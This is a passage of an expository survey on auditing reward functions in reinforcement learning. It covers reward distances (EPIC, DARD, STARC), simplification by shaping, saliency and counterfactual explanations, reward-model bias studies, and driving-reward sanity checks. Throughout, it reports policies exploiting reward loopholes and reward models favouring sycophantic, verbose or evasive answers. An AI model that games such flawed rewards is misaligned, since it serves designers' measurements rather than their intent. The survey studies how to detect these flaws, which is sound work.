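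The four-cell row shows how loose the bound is. The faulty reward there adds a bonus of 2 for every step into B to the goal reward of 10. At a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal policy for this reward never enters G, so starting from C it loses the entire 10. Yet the EPIC distance between the faulty reward and the goal reward alone, computed over the five possible moves, is only 0.12, which looks reassuring beside the figures for PointMaze. The theorem permits this loss because 16 ÷ (1 − γ) alone is 160.

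### DARD and STARC: use what the environment allows

EPIC draws states and next states independently, so it evaluates rewards on impossible transitions. This lets it cover changes in the environment, but it is a problem for learned rewards. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No training data resembles that, so a learned reward's value for it is likely to be arbitrary.

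Their distance, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), keeps the Pearson distance but changes the averages:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that a model of the environment predicts after a random action in s, and S″ is a state it predicts after a random action in s′. The first two averages therefore use only moves that are possible under the model. The last average uses moves from S′ to S″, which may not be possible, but they are usually much closer to real moves than EPIC's.

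Wulfe and colleagues tested EPIC and DARD on a simulated robot arm called Reacher. Training on a reward fitted to labels led to a return of 82.3, and training on one fitted to preferences led to 32.8. With random actions as coverage, the EPIC distance to the true reward was slightly smaller for the worse reward (0.165) than for the better one (0.182). DARD ordered them correctly, with a distance of 0.064 for the worse reward and 0.050 for the better one.

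The order of the DARD distances was more informative than their size. In the other environment, where an agent dodges bouncing balls, a preference-based reward had a larger DARD distance of 0.110 but led to a return of 10.8, compared with 12.0 for a shaped version of the true reward. No single cut-off would have separated harmless distances from harmful ones in both environments. DARD also does badly when all nearby moves have almost the same reward, as with a robot that takes tiny time steps towards a target, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison. If the model of the environment is wrong, DARD can make different rewards look equivalent.

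*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison; Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that use the environment more fully. They remove both shaping and S′-redistribution, which means moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. For example, if an action has two equally likely outcomes, a reward of 5 for each is equivalent to a reward of 10 for one and 0 for the other. Rewards for impossible moves also have no effect on the distances.

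A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Pick any fixed policy π, such as random actions, and work out V(s), its expected return from each state under the reward in question. Replace the reward for taking action a in state s by the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the next states S′ that the action can lead to.
2. Divide the result by its overall size, to remove scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardized rewards.

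*STARC* allows several measures of size and distance. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version that runs from 0, when two rewards rank policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. The paper puts unrelated rewards near 0.5, although with ordinary Euclidean distance two standardized rewards at right angles are 0.71 apart.

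The four-cell row shows the effect of taking the environment into account. With π as the policy of always walking towards G, STARC's first step turns the goal reward into a penalty of 1.71 for moving from B to A and 1.90 for moving from C to B, with 0 everywhere else. It turns the faulty reward, which has the bonus at B, into gains of 0.09 and 0.10 for the same two moves. After scaling, the two rewards are exact negatives of each other, so the STARC distance is 1. The faulty reward ranks policies in reverse because the robot enters B on every second move until it reaches G, and at this discount factor every delay increases the total discounted reward. At a discount factor of 0.8, the two rewards rank policies identically and the STARC distance is 0. The EPIC distance is 0.12 at both discount factors.

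*STARC* proves bounds in both directions. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under R₁. If R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) × distance.

This covers any such change of policy, so it applies even if training stops short of the optimum. Conversely, there is some pair of policies, ranked this way by R₂, for which the loss is at least L times the same product. A large distance therefore guarantees that R₂ ranks some harmful change favorably, though training may never make that change. U and L are constants for a given environment. The theorems prove that they exist, but that isn't enough to convert a distance of 0.1 into a percentage of lost return.

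Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same measures of size and distance. A different measure raised the STARC figure to 0.873. The results were less precise in Reacher, where they had to estimate the distance from samples. On a scale from 0 to 2, a shaped copy of the true reward should have been at 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, lesser target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order was right, but someone who checked a single candidate reward and got 0.90 could not have told whether its true distance was 0.

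### A distance needs a trusted reward

All these distances compare one reward with another, so a checker can find a flaw only if one of the two is trustworthy. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest learning several rewards with different methods or data and looking for clusters, since a result that several methods reach is more likely to be correct. But methods that learn from the same flawed judgements can make the same mistake. Jenner and Gleave accept that clustering can't show whether any reward in the cluster is right.

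The need for a true reward was still a problem in 2026, when *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues) gave it as the reason for not using EPIC, DARD or STARC to help people design rewards. The paper measured agreement with human preferences instead. Other researchers have used EPIC during training rather than to check rewards beforehand. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) uses it as an objective to minimize, and *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) uses it to regulate how far apart several learned rewards lie. An algorithm that minimizes a distance could exploit gaps in the distance's coverage, as Mirage was designed to do.

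A trusted reward is available in one common case, when a designer adds bonuses to a simple reward known to be correct. Comparing the reward before and after the addition can catch a bonus like the one at B, as long as the distance accounts for the environment and the discount factor.

### Searching for the simplest equivalent reward

When there is no trusted reward to compare it with, a reward has to be inspected and judged by a person. Jenner and Gleave search for a simpler equivalent reward to make this easier. They call the search "preprocessing" because it comes before plotting or any other method of interpretation, such as saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that affect a reward most.

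They score readability with two costs, each an average over a chosen set of transitions:

sparsity cost = average of f(r(s, a, s′))

smoothness cost = average of f(r(this step) − r(next step))

The function f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|). A low sparsity cost means that most rewards are near zero, so the reader can concentrate on the few that are not. The logarithm favors sparse rewards more strongly than |x| does. One reward of 10 and ten rewards of 1 both total 10 under |x|, but they total 2.4 and 6.9 under the logarithm. A low smoothness cost means that the reward changes little from one step to the next, so the reader can follow a trend.

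The search works by gradient descent:

1. Start with some potential Φ. In a gridworld this is a table with one number per state. In a larger environment it is a linear function or a small neural network.
2. Take a batch of transitions and compute r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each.
3. Compute the cost of these new rewards and adjust Φ in the direction that lowers it.
4. Repeat until the cost stops falling, and plot the result.

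The gradient passes through the potential and the cost but not through the original reward, so the checker only needs to be able to evaluate that reward. Jenner and Gleave keep the reward's scale fixed because the search could otherwise reduce either cost by shrinking the whole reward.

They first tried rewards with a known simple form, in 10×10 gridworlds. Goal gives 1 at a corner square and 0 elsewhere, and Path favours a diagonal route to the goal. They disguised each reward by shaping it with three different potentials, one based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that one, and a random one. The heatmaps of the disguised rewards were hard to interpret. After preprocessing, they all looked close to the original, with either cost and either choice of f. Path is the more demanding test because the original reward isn't sparse.

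The four-cell row shows why recovery isn't guaranteed. With only the goal reward, the absolute values of the rewards for the five possible moves add up to 10. Potentials of 8.1, 9 and 10 at A, B and C reduce the total to 3.61, the lowest any potential can give. They remove the reward for entering G and add penalties for the two wrong moves.

| Move | Goal reward | Its sparsest equivalent | Goal reward plus bonus at B | Its sparsest equivalent, discount 0.9 | Its sparsest equivalent, discount 0.8 |
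|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | −1.71 | 0 | 0.09 | −1.28 |
| B to C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C to B | 0 | −1.90 | 2 | 0.10 | −1.60 |
| C to G | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute values | 10 | 3.61 | 14 | 0.19 | 2.88 |

A designer who wanted the robot to reach G might not recognize a reward that gives nothing for getting there. The equivalent reward with the lowest cost may not be the one the designer had in mind, and it can depend on the size of the environment. In a row with up to eight cells before the goal, penalizing wrong moves has a lower cost than rewarding the goal. With nine or more cells, there are so many wrong moves that the plain goal reward has the lowest cost. That may be why preprocessing kept the goal reward in a grid of 100 squares. Jenner and Gleave recommend showing the user several simplified versions, one for each cost function,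 to reduce the risk of confusion.

The last two columns show where preprocessing is most useful. Before preprocessing, the faulty reward seems to favour G strongly, with 10 for the goal and 2 for the bonus. In its sparsest equivalent at a discount factor of 0.9, only moves away from the goal have positive rewards. At 0.8, where the bonus is harmless, the same moves have negative rewards. A designer could identify the flaw from the signs of these rewards.

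### Learned rewards and the noise that stayed

The results were weaker for learned rewards. Jenner and Gleave trained reward models for Goal and Path on synthetic data, using either preference comparisons or AIRL. After preprocessing, the goal tended to stand out a little more in the preference-based models, but the heatmaps were still noisy and hard to understand. The AIRL models differed even more from the true reward, and no potential could remove the difference.

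They also tested mountain car, a standard control task in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. It has infinitely many transitions, so they plotted the reward over time while an expert drove. One reward model had learned from preferences based on the true reward, and the other from preferences based on a shaped version of it, meant to imitate people who give credit for progress. Preprocessing made both curves considerably simpler, especially the second, though both kept some noise. The sparsity cost worked better than the smoothness cost.

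Jenner and Gleave interpreted this noise as real error in the learned rewards. If a learned reward were only a shaped version of the true one, some potential would remove the noise. The search might have missed that potential, so they tested it on shaped versions of the true mountain-car reward. For two simple shapings, it recovered the true reward exactly, up to a constant, so they concluded that the noise left in the learned rewards was probably not shaping.

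The argument is persuasive for simple potentials. In a third test with a more complex shaping, preprocessing simplified the reward a lot but didn't fully recover it, so some of the noise left in a learned reward could still come from an imperfect search. The noise may also be real but harmless. In PointMaze, the reward that Gleave and colleagues fitted to preferences wasn't equivalent to the true reward either, but policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true one. Preprocessing can show that a learned reward contains errors, but a checker can't tell from the size of the noise on a plot whether training will exploit it. Jenner and Gleave leave readers to judge the plots, and don't report how many harmful flaws people found by using them.

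Allowing more kinds of change might remove more noise. If the environment will stay fixed, for instance, the search could also use S′-redistribution, but the simplified reward may then no longer be equivalent in another environment. For example, if a change in the environment makes one outcome certain for the action that had two equally likely outcomes, the version that gives 5 for each outcome still gives 5, while the other gives 10 or nothing. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a much stronger result. If a learning method can't distinguish rewards that differ only by S′-redistribution, the average reward it assigns to an action can take any value wherever the new environment changes that action's outcome probabilities.

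### When equivalent rewards train differently

Jenner and Gleave caution that even when the original and simplified rewards are exactly equivalent, training on them may produce different policies, because shaping can make the optimal policy easier or harder to find. They consider this problem most serious where optimization is difficult, and think only trained practitioners are likely to be able to take it into account.

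In the four-cell row, the goal reward gives a learner no feedback until it first reaches G. The sparsest equivalent of that reward penalizes a wrong move immediately, so even a learner that looks only one step ahead will choose correctly. Someone who inspects the simplified version may expect training to go more smoothly than it will. If the original reward contains helpful shaping, they may instead expect training to be harder than it will be, because preprocessing hides that shaping. With a random potential, the plot after preprocessing may show a sensible goal while the reward used in training keeps steering the learner away from it.

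If a designer trains on the simplified reward, the checker has at least inspected the reward in use, but the designer loses whatever help the original shaping provided.

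## Looking at what a learned reward responds to, 2019–2026

Preprocessing makes a reward easier to plot, but the checker still has to choose what to plot. In a small environment, the obvious choice is a heatmap that colours each state by its reward. For the four-cell row with the faulty bonus, a heatmap would show 0 for entering A or C, 2 for B and 10 for G. A designer who had forgotten about the bonus would spot it immediately. But the heatmap doesn't show that the robot can collect the bonus repeatedly, and it looks the same at discount factors of 0.8 and 0.9, even though the bonus is harmless at 0.8 and not at 0.9.

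Plotting the reward over time during a single run fills part of this gap. If the robot wanders between C and B, the plot runs 2, 0, 2, 0, which shows that it earns the same reward repeatedly. Time plots also work in environments with too many states to colour, but they only cover the states visited in the plotted runs. The Mirage reward, which Gleave and colleagues built to be wrong near an out-of-the-way spot in a maze, would look fine along an expert's route to the goal, but a heatmap of the whole maze would show an unexpected bright patch near that spot.

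### Replacing the reward with a simpler model

Neither plot helps much when a state has dozens of features. In *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes*, Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos (2019) approximated the reward with decision trees, which predict it through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. They then measured each feature's importance globally and locally. The global measure, Gini importance, adds up how much the questions about a feature help the tree separate different rewards. The local measure, LIME, samples states close to the one of interest, fits a linear formula to their rewards and uses the formula's weights as the measure of importance. Russell and Santos proposed trusting the explanation if the two measures rank the features in a similar order.

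The two rankings can differ even when the explanation is correct. A pedestrian on the road matters a great deal in a few states and not at all in the rest, so that feature would rank high locally and low globally. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) raise a more serious problem in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. The simplified model may leave out a flaw in the reward. If a reward is wrong in one state out of a thousand, a small tree can ignore that state and still match the reward in the other 999, even though a policy trained on the reward may learn to go straight to that state.

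### Saliency, occlusion and hand-made inputs

Michaud and colleagues examined the learned reward itself. Gradient saliency measures how sensitive the reward is to a small change in one input, such as a pixel's brightness. Occlusion blurs each patch of an image in turn and records the effect on the reward. It works better than gradient saliency when the relevant features are whole objects. Both methods produce a map of the inputs that affect the reward. The checker uses the map to guess what rule the reward follows, then tests the guess on counterfactual inputs, which are hand-made situations that may never occur naturally.

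The learning task in these experiments was easy. The algorithm received the true reward for each step that an expert policy took and only had to reproduce it, rather than infer a reward from human choices. The learned rewards still followed some surprising rules.

One environment, CoinFlipGoal, is a small gridworld with a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. Working this out takes two pictures, one from before the step, to see where the goal is, and one from after it, to see whether the agent is now on top of it. The saliency maps showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the second picture. Michaud and colleagues guessed that its actual rule was to give 0 if a goal is visible and 1 if none is. They tested this with three hand-made transitions:

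| Hand-made transition | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Agent reaches one of two goals | 1 | close to 0 |
| Agent reaches one of many goals | 1 | large negative number |

So the learned reward penalized visible goals instead of rewarding the agent for reaching one. Despite this apparent flaw, when Michaud and colleagues trained policies with PPO, a policy-gradient method, those trained on the learned reward achieved almost the same true return as those trained on the true reward, both in CoinFlipGoal and in a new environment with two goals. This is probably because covering one of the two goals leaves only one visible, which raises the learned reward from slightly below zero to about zero. No other position gives a higher learned reward, so the agent still heads for a goal.

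The flag was therefore a false alarm in both environments, but it could be correct in another. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object and earn a true return of 0.

Michaud and colleagues also studied two Atari games in which each scoring event gives a reward of 1. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of blocks, the occlusion maps centred on the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they centred on the score display. Seaquest updates its display on the same step as the reward, so the learned reward only had to detect a change in those pixels. Breakout updates its display one step later, too late for the learned reward to use. The researchers then hid the display and plotted both learned rewards over time. The Breakout reward still rose to 1 when the player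 scored, while the Seaquest reward became much noisier.

They also trained policies on these rewards. The last column is the return from the learned reward as a share of the return from the true one.

| Game | Score display | True return, trained on true reward | True return, trained on learned reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
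| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The training results don't support passing the Breakout reward and rejecting the Seaquest one, as a checker who went by the maps would have done. Relative to the true reward, the Breakout reward did about as badly as the Seaquest reward. Hiding the display should have made the Seaquest reward much worse, but its share of the true reward's return rose from 41% to 58%. That rise may be chance, since Michaud and colleagues give only one figure per setting and no margin of error.

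Michaud and colleagues conclude that saliency methods highlight major differences but also many irrelevant ones, because the methods treat every change in the output equally, even if it doesn't affect the ranking of policies. For example, potential shaping based on the distance to a wall would highlight the wall on the map without affecting which policy is best. They suggest EPIC as a starting point for better methods. They also warn that saliency methods may create a false sense of security, since nothing guarantees that these methods will reveal a flaw.

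### Testing explanations against what a person expects

A saliency map is more useful to someone who knows what it should look like. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) bases a verification test on this idea. In the paper's example, a self-driving car learns from drivers who stop for a person walking two dogs, but the data contain no dog on its own. The data fit a reward for stopping for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object.

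The test goes as follows:

1. The tester picks a state from the training data and asks for the reward there, together with the weight of each feature.
2. The tester approves or rejects this explanation. A very low weight for dogs, for instance, suggests that the car may not stop for a dog alone, although the data contain no such case.
3. After a rejection, the tester either supplies the correct weights or chooses between the explanations that two candidate rewards give for the same state.
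4. The algorithm updates its estimate of the reward, and the test starts again until every explanation passes.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s), its gradient with respect to the features is the list of weights, so a single correct explanation determines the whole reward. A saliency map, as Mahmud and colleagues use the term, contains only the absolute values of the weights, which leaves up to 2ᵈ possible rewards, or 32 for five features. Each choice between two explanations halves the remaining set of rewards on average, so about seven choices rule out 99% of them. This estimate assumes that the explanations point in random directions, which Mahmud and colleagues concede may not be true.

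They tried the method in five small environments whose training data contained misleading coincidences. In Coin Rush, for example, coins and enemies always had the same colours during training but could have other colours in the test. They computed policies from the learned rewards and ran them in the test environments. The first four rows below are average costs (lower is better), and the last is an average return (higher is better).

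| Environment | Unverified reward | Verified with gradients | Verified with absolute values | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water World | 6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Dog Walk | 4.19 | 2.01 | 15.6 | 2.00 |
| Lava Land | 7.72 | 2.50 | 5.50 | 2.50 |
| Road navigation | 6.20 | 4.41 | 4.51 | 3.58 |
| Coin Rush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Verification with gradients brought the policies close to the best possible in four of the five environments. In Dog Walk, verification with absolute values led to much worse policies than no verification. These explanations showed that dogs mattered but not whether meeting one was good or bad, so a tester could approve a reward with the wrong sign.

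The flaws were real in these environments, since the policies computed from the unverified rewards did badly. But Mahmud and colleagues had chosen data with known coincidences, and they describe no human participants. Their tests used 60 random seeds and 64 or 256 choices between explanations, so the tester was presumably a program that knew the intended reward. A human tester who hadn't thought about dogs might approve the first explanation.

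People may find it easier to compare two courses of events than to read a list of weights. Wehner's thesis, *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), proposed showing people such pairs so that they could spot a flaw and correct it with new demonstrations. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert (2024) give the example of a car that earns an average reward of 4 for driving straight but 2 for swerving from the same starting point, which suggests that the reward penalizes swerving. A search algorithm generates the alternatives. It favors pairs of short, realistic trajectories that are similar to each other but have very different rewards, begin at an important moment, and differ from earlier pairs.

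They tested this on a reward learned from 1,000 demonstrations in a gridworld where an agent rescues people from a burning building. In place of human users, they trained a neural network on 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-made features, and used it to predict the rewards in new pairs. The correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards was at most 0.60, which left much of the variation in reward unexplained. Of the qualities they had asked for, a large difference in reward contributed most to making the pairs informative.

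Wehner and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove that the pairs would inform a person. They mention earlier experiments on how well simple explanations of linear rewards work and how much mental effort they take, but their own reward was a neural network. The search also needs a policy already trained on the reward. The researchers had one because they learned the reward with AIRL, which also produces a policy. With other methods, the checker would have to train a policy first, even though the check was meant to come before training.

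### Scoring every one-word answer

A language model's vocabulary is finite, so researchers can test a reward model on every one-token answer, though not on every possible text. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open-source reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, a word fragment or a symbol, and each vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine ranked in the top twenty of RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. The researchers also asked for the best thing ever and the worst thing ever.

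Two models from the same developer produced quite different rankings. The one built on Google's Gemma 2 ranked "LOVE" first and also gave high scores to "wonder" and "sonder". The one built on Meta's Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma-based model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's went mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that these groups are mentioned disproportionately often in the unsafe or rejected answers in the training data.

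To measure disagreement, the researchers had the models rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts from a website where users choose which of two items they rank higher. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.55 between two models, which means that they put about 78% of pairs in the same order, assuming no ties, where chance would give 50%. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, but one chose "Sports bra" and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Because the models differ this much, a checker can't treat one highly rated reward model as a substitute for another. Between the models and the website's users, τ averaged 0.29, or about 65% of pairs on the same assumption. The users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, and the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The users weren't a representative sample,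 so this gap alone doesn't show which ranking is at fault.

Two other findings look more like something a policy could exploit. Evasive answers such as "depends" scored well whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing ever. Christian and colleagues also ran an automated search for high-scoring answers of several tokens. In the Gemma-based model, "LOVE" scored 4.56 on its own and 9.05 when enclosed in the asterisks that mark bold type. A later section describes searchers that learn to find such exploits.

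The study did not train a policy on any of the ten reward models. Christian and colleagues say it remains unclear how these biases would interact with the starting model and the penalty for drifting from it. Most of the odd tokens would probably never matter, because a policy would almost never sample them.

Some of the differences come from the underlying language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) tracked reward models based on Llama and Gemma during preference training. Early on, the Llama-based models favoured words about agency, while the Gemma-based models favoured words about communion, meaning connection with others. Both biases faded as training went on. More preference data reduced them, but the source of the data made little difference. A checker could therefore expect a reward model trained on few preferences to retain more of the underlying model's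 biases.

Other researchers start from a suspected bias instead of an exhaustive list. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them. They also found new biases towards particular language models' styles and new biases related to answer order. They reduced the simpler biases with a correction inside the model that needed few labelled examples. They call this "mechanistic reward shaping". Unlike potential shaping, it is meant to change which outputs score best.

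*RewardExplainer* (2026) automatically searches for biases in a reward model by using counterfactual pairs to filter candidate explanations of the model's preferences. Six potential reward-hacking mechanisms remained after filtering. Fine-tuning three reward models on data that targeted these mechanisms improved their scores on two bias benchmarks. To control for the effect of extra training, the study compared this with fine-tuning on an equal amount of general preference data.

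### Looking inside the reward model

All these methods treat the reward model as a box with inputs and outputs. *reward-lens*, a software library, opens the box. A typical reward model is a language model with a different last step. Each of its layers has two parts, an attention block, which gathers information from other words, and an MLP, which processes the result. Each part adds a vector to a running total h. At the end, the reward head combines the final total with a fixed weight vector w and a constant b:

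r = w·h_final + b

Since h_final is the sum of the vector for the input and everything the layers added, the reward splits exactly into one number per part:

r = w·h_input + (w·attention₁ + w·MLP₁) + (w·attention₂ + w·MLP₂) + … + b

The library computes these numbers and also applies the reward head to the running total after each layer, as if the model stopped there. This shows where the preference for one answer over another appears. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) tested this on about 695 pairs of answers with each of two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. In Skywork, half of the final gap between the better and worse answer appeared only about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate objectives, half the gap appeared between 64% and 78% of the way through. The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 96% of pairs.

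A large contribution to the reward from the last layers does not show that the preference is computed there. Nadaf replaced each part's output for the better answer with its output for the worse one and measured how much the reward changed. For one pair in Skywork, the last MLP contributed 5.60 to the reward, yet replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing the first MLP's output changed the reward by 30.31. Across the 64 parts, the average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. Later parts take the outputs of earlier parts as input, so a change at the start affects everything after it, while other routes through the model can compensate for a change near the end. Nadaf ran this test on only three pairs per model, but none of the six correlations was clearly positive.

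Someone who used the contributions to decide which part of a reward model to repair could therefore pick one that hardly matters. The library's other results also need caution. In its short tests for known biases, ArmoRM rewarded confident wording and Skywork penalized it, but each result is based on at most three pairs of answers.

Nadaf also extracted a direction inside the model for each of six concepts and added it to the running total. In Skywork, adding the direction for agreement raised the reward the most, although Skywork had strongly penalized sycophantic answers in the short tests. Adding the directions for confidence and hedging also raised it. Since confidence and hedging are near opposites, the directions may partly capture something all the examples shared, such as the general style of a good answer.

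Sparse autoencoders can find such directions without anyone choosing the concepts beforehand. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and represents each internal state as a combination of only a few of them, in the hope that each direction corresponds to one recognizable feature. *SAFER* (2025) applies this to a reward model, using pairs of chosen and rejected answers to find the features related to safety. It then tests these features by using them to corrupt or clean preference data. With a linear reward head, a feature's direction multiplied by w gives the reward per unit of that feature. If a few features accounted for most of the reward, a checker could read them as a short list. Nadaf had proposed testing whether they do, but had not yet run the experiment.

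### Which findings training confirmed

Few of these studies trained a policy on the reward they examined. Michaud and colleagues did so for the two rewards that saliency flagged, and found one false alarm and one unclear result. Training policies confirmed the problems that Mahmud and colleagues had flagged, but the misleading coincidences had been introduced deliberately. Christian and colleagues and Nadaf trained no policies. Nadaf proposes a direct test, which is to leave one quality out of a reward model's evaluation, predict that a policy will neglect it, and then train the policy to check the prediction.

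The closest evidence for language reward models comes from *BiasReducer* (2026), which edits reward models to remove known biases. The researchers used GRPO to train two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the original and edited versions of one reward model. Training on the edited version produced less verbose and less sycophantic answers of similar quality. Using the edited version to choose the best of several answers, without any training, had the same effect. So a bias in a reward model can reach the policy, and editing the reward model first can reduce it. Since quality stayed about the same, the harm from the bias depends on how much the designer minds long or flattering answers. Researchers had suspected both verbosity and sycophancy for years. Nobody has run the same experiment on the stranger findings, such as the low scores for words that name minority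 groups, so it isn't known whether a policy would learn to avoid those words.

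## Testing a reward against people's rankings, 2021–2026

Nearly everyone can say that a drive ending in a crash is worse than leaving the car parked, though few can say how many points a reward function should deduct for the crash. A checker can test a reward function against such rankings without a true reward, a model of the environment or access to a network's internals. Knox and colleagues included this test in a list of eight sanity checks, which they applied to published reward functions for autonomous driving.

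A reward function for driving is hard to write because it has to weigh progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, passenger comfort and the effects on people outside the car. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would weigh these differently. Much of a trip's value also comes at the end, which tempts designers to add shaping rewards along the way.

In the table below, a trajectory is one course of events, such as a single drive, and an attribute is something the reward counts, such as collisions.

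| Check | What the designer looks for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of its results |
| Preference order | Two trajectories that people and the reward rank in opposite orders |
| Indifference points | Risks that people would refuse but that raise the expected return |
| Learnable loopholes | Unwanted habits of a trained policy that raise its return |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but don't affect the reward |
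| Redundant attributes | Outcomes that the reward counts twice |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights that someone adjusted until an agent behaved well |
| Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, ending rule or time step |

In the 2021 preprint, failing one of the top four checks means the reward has a flaw, while failing one of the bottom four is only a warning. In the 2023 journal version, Knox and colleagues also count missing attributes as a flaw.

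### How the checks work

The shaping check follows the rule in two standard textbooks that a reward should measure outcomes and leave the agent to work out how to achieve them. A penalty for fuel use, which is an outcome, could discourage a car from accelerating out of danger. But if the weights are correct, the penalty for a collision far outweighs the one for fuel, so giving up some fuel economy for safety makes the trip better overall. Keeping to the centre of the lane has no value in itself, so a policy that collects a bonus for it may make the trip worse.

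A designer can check a reward against people's preferences by computing the returns of two trajectories that people clearly rank. If the trajectory people consider worse has the higher return, the reward is flawed. A single pair can prove this but doesn't show how serious the flaw is, although a strong human preference suggests that it matters.

Suppose a full trip earns 100 points, spread evenly along the route, and staying parked earns 0. A car that crashes halfway has already earned 50. If the penalty for crashing is 20 points, the crashed car finishes with 30, more than the parked car, so the reward fails. If the penalty is 100, the crashed car finishes with −50 and the reward passes.

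A reward that passes can still encourage too much risk, which is what the indifference check measures. It asks how likely success would have to be before driving is exactly as good as staying parked. This probability p satisfies

G(parked) = p × G(full trip) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the return. With a penalty of 100, the equation is 0 = 100p − 50(1 − p), so p is one third. A car that completes one trip in three and crashes on the other two therefore does as well as a parked car. Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance:

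distance per crash = (p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

The fraction p ÷ (1 − p) is the number of full trips per crash, and the added 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. Here the distance per crash is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 trip. If the trip is 10 km, any policy that crashes less often than once every 10 km scores better than staying parked.

| Crash penalty | Return of a crash halfway | Success probability at which driving equals parking | Distance per crash for a 10 km trip |
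|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +30 | None: even certain crashes beat parking | None |
| 100 | −50 | 0.33 | 10 km |
| 1,000 | −950 | 0.905 | 100 km |
| 1,000,000 | −999,950 | 0.9999 | 100,000 km |

For penalties that pass the preference check, the distance per crash is the penalty divided by 10, the reward per kilometre. To make parking better unless the car can drive 100,000 km per crash, a designer therefore needs a penalty of a million, which is 10,000 times the value of a full trip.

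One objection is that such a large penalty could stop the agent from learning. An untrained driver crashes constantly, so it may correctly learn not to drive, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. The smaller penalty is then temporary shaping, and the true reward doesn't change.

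Even with a penalty of 20, crashing isn't optimal, because a safe arrival earns 100 and a crash only 30. The flaw matters when a policy can gain by taking risks. Suppose driving fast adds 5 points on arrival but sometimes causes a crash halfway. With a penalty of 20, driving fast has the higher expected return if fewer than one trip in 15 ends in a crash. With a penalty of 100, the limit is one in 31. A policy that can drive slowly without ever crashing could learn to drive fast and crash regularly under either reward.

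The loophole check normally starts from a trained policy that does something unwanted. The designer estimates the return of the observed trajectory, edits the trajectory just enough to remove the unwanted behaviour, and estimates the return again. If the return falls, the reward function probably has a loophole. In the four-cell row, for instance, cutting the detour through B lowers the return from 10.1 to 10. The comparison doesn't require training a policy, so a designer could also apply it to imagined behaviour.

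The warnings are less conclusive. A reward may be missing an attribute, such as passenger comfort. If it counts progress but not comfort, the car may learn to accelerate and brake harshly. A reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice. Removing the overlap takes care, because collisions also hurt people and repair costs also reflect ordinary wear.

### The audit of 19 driving rewards

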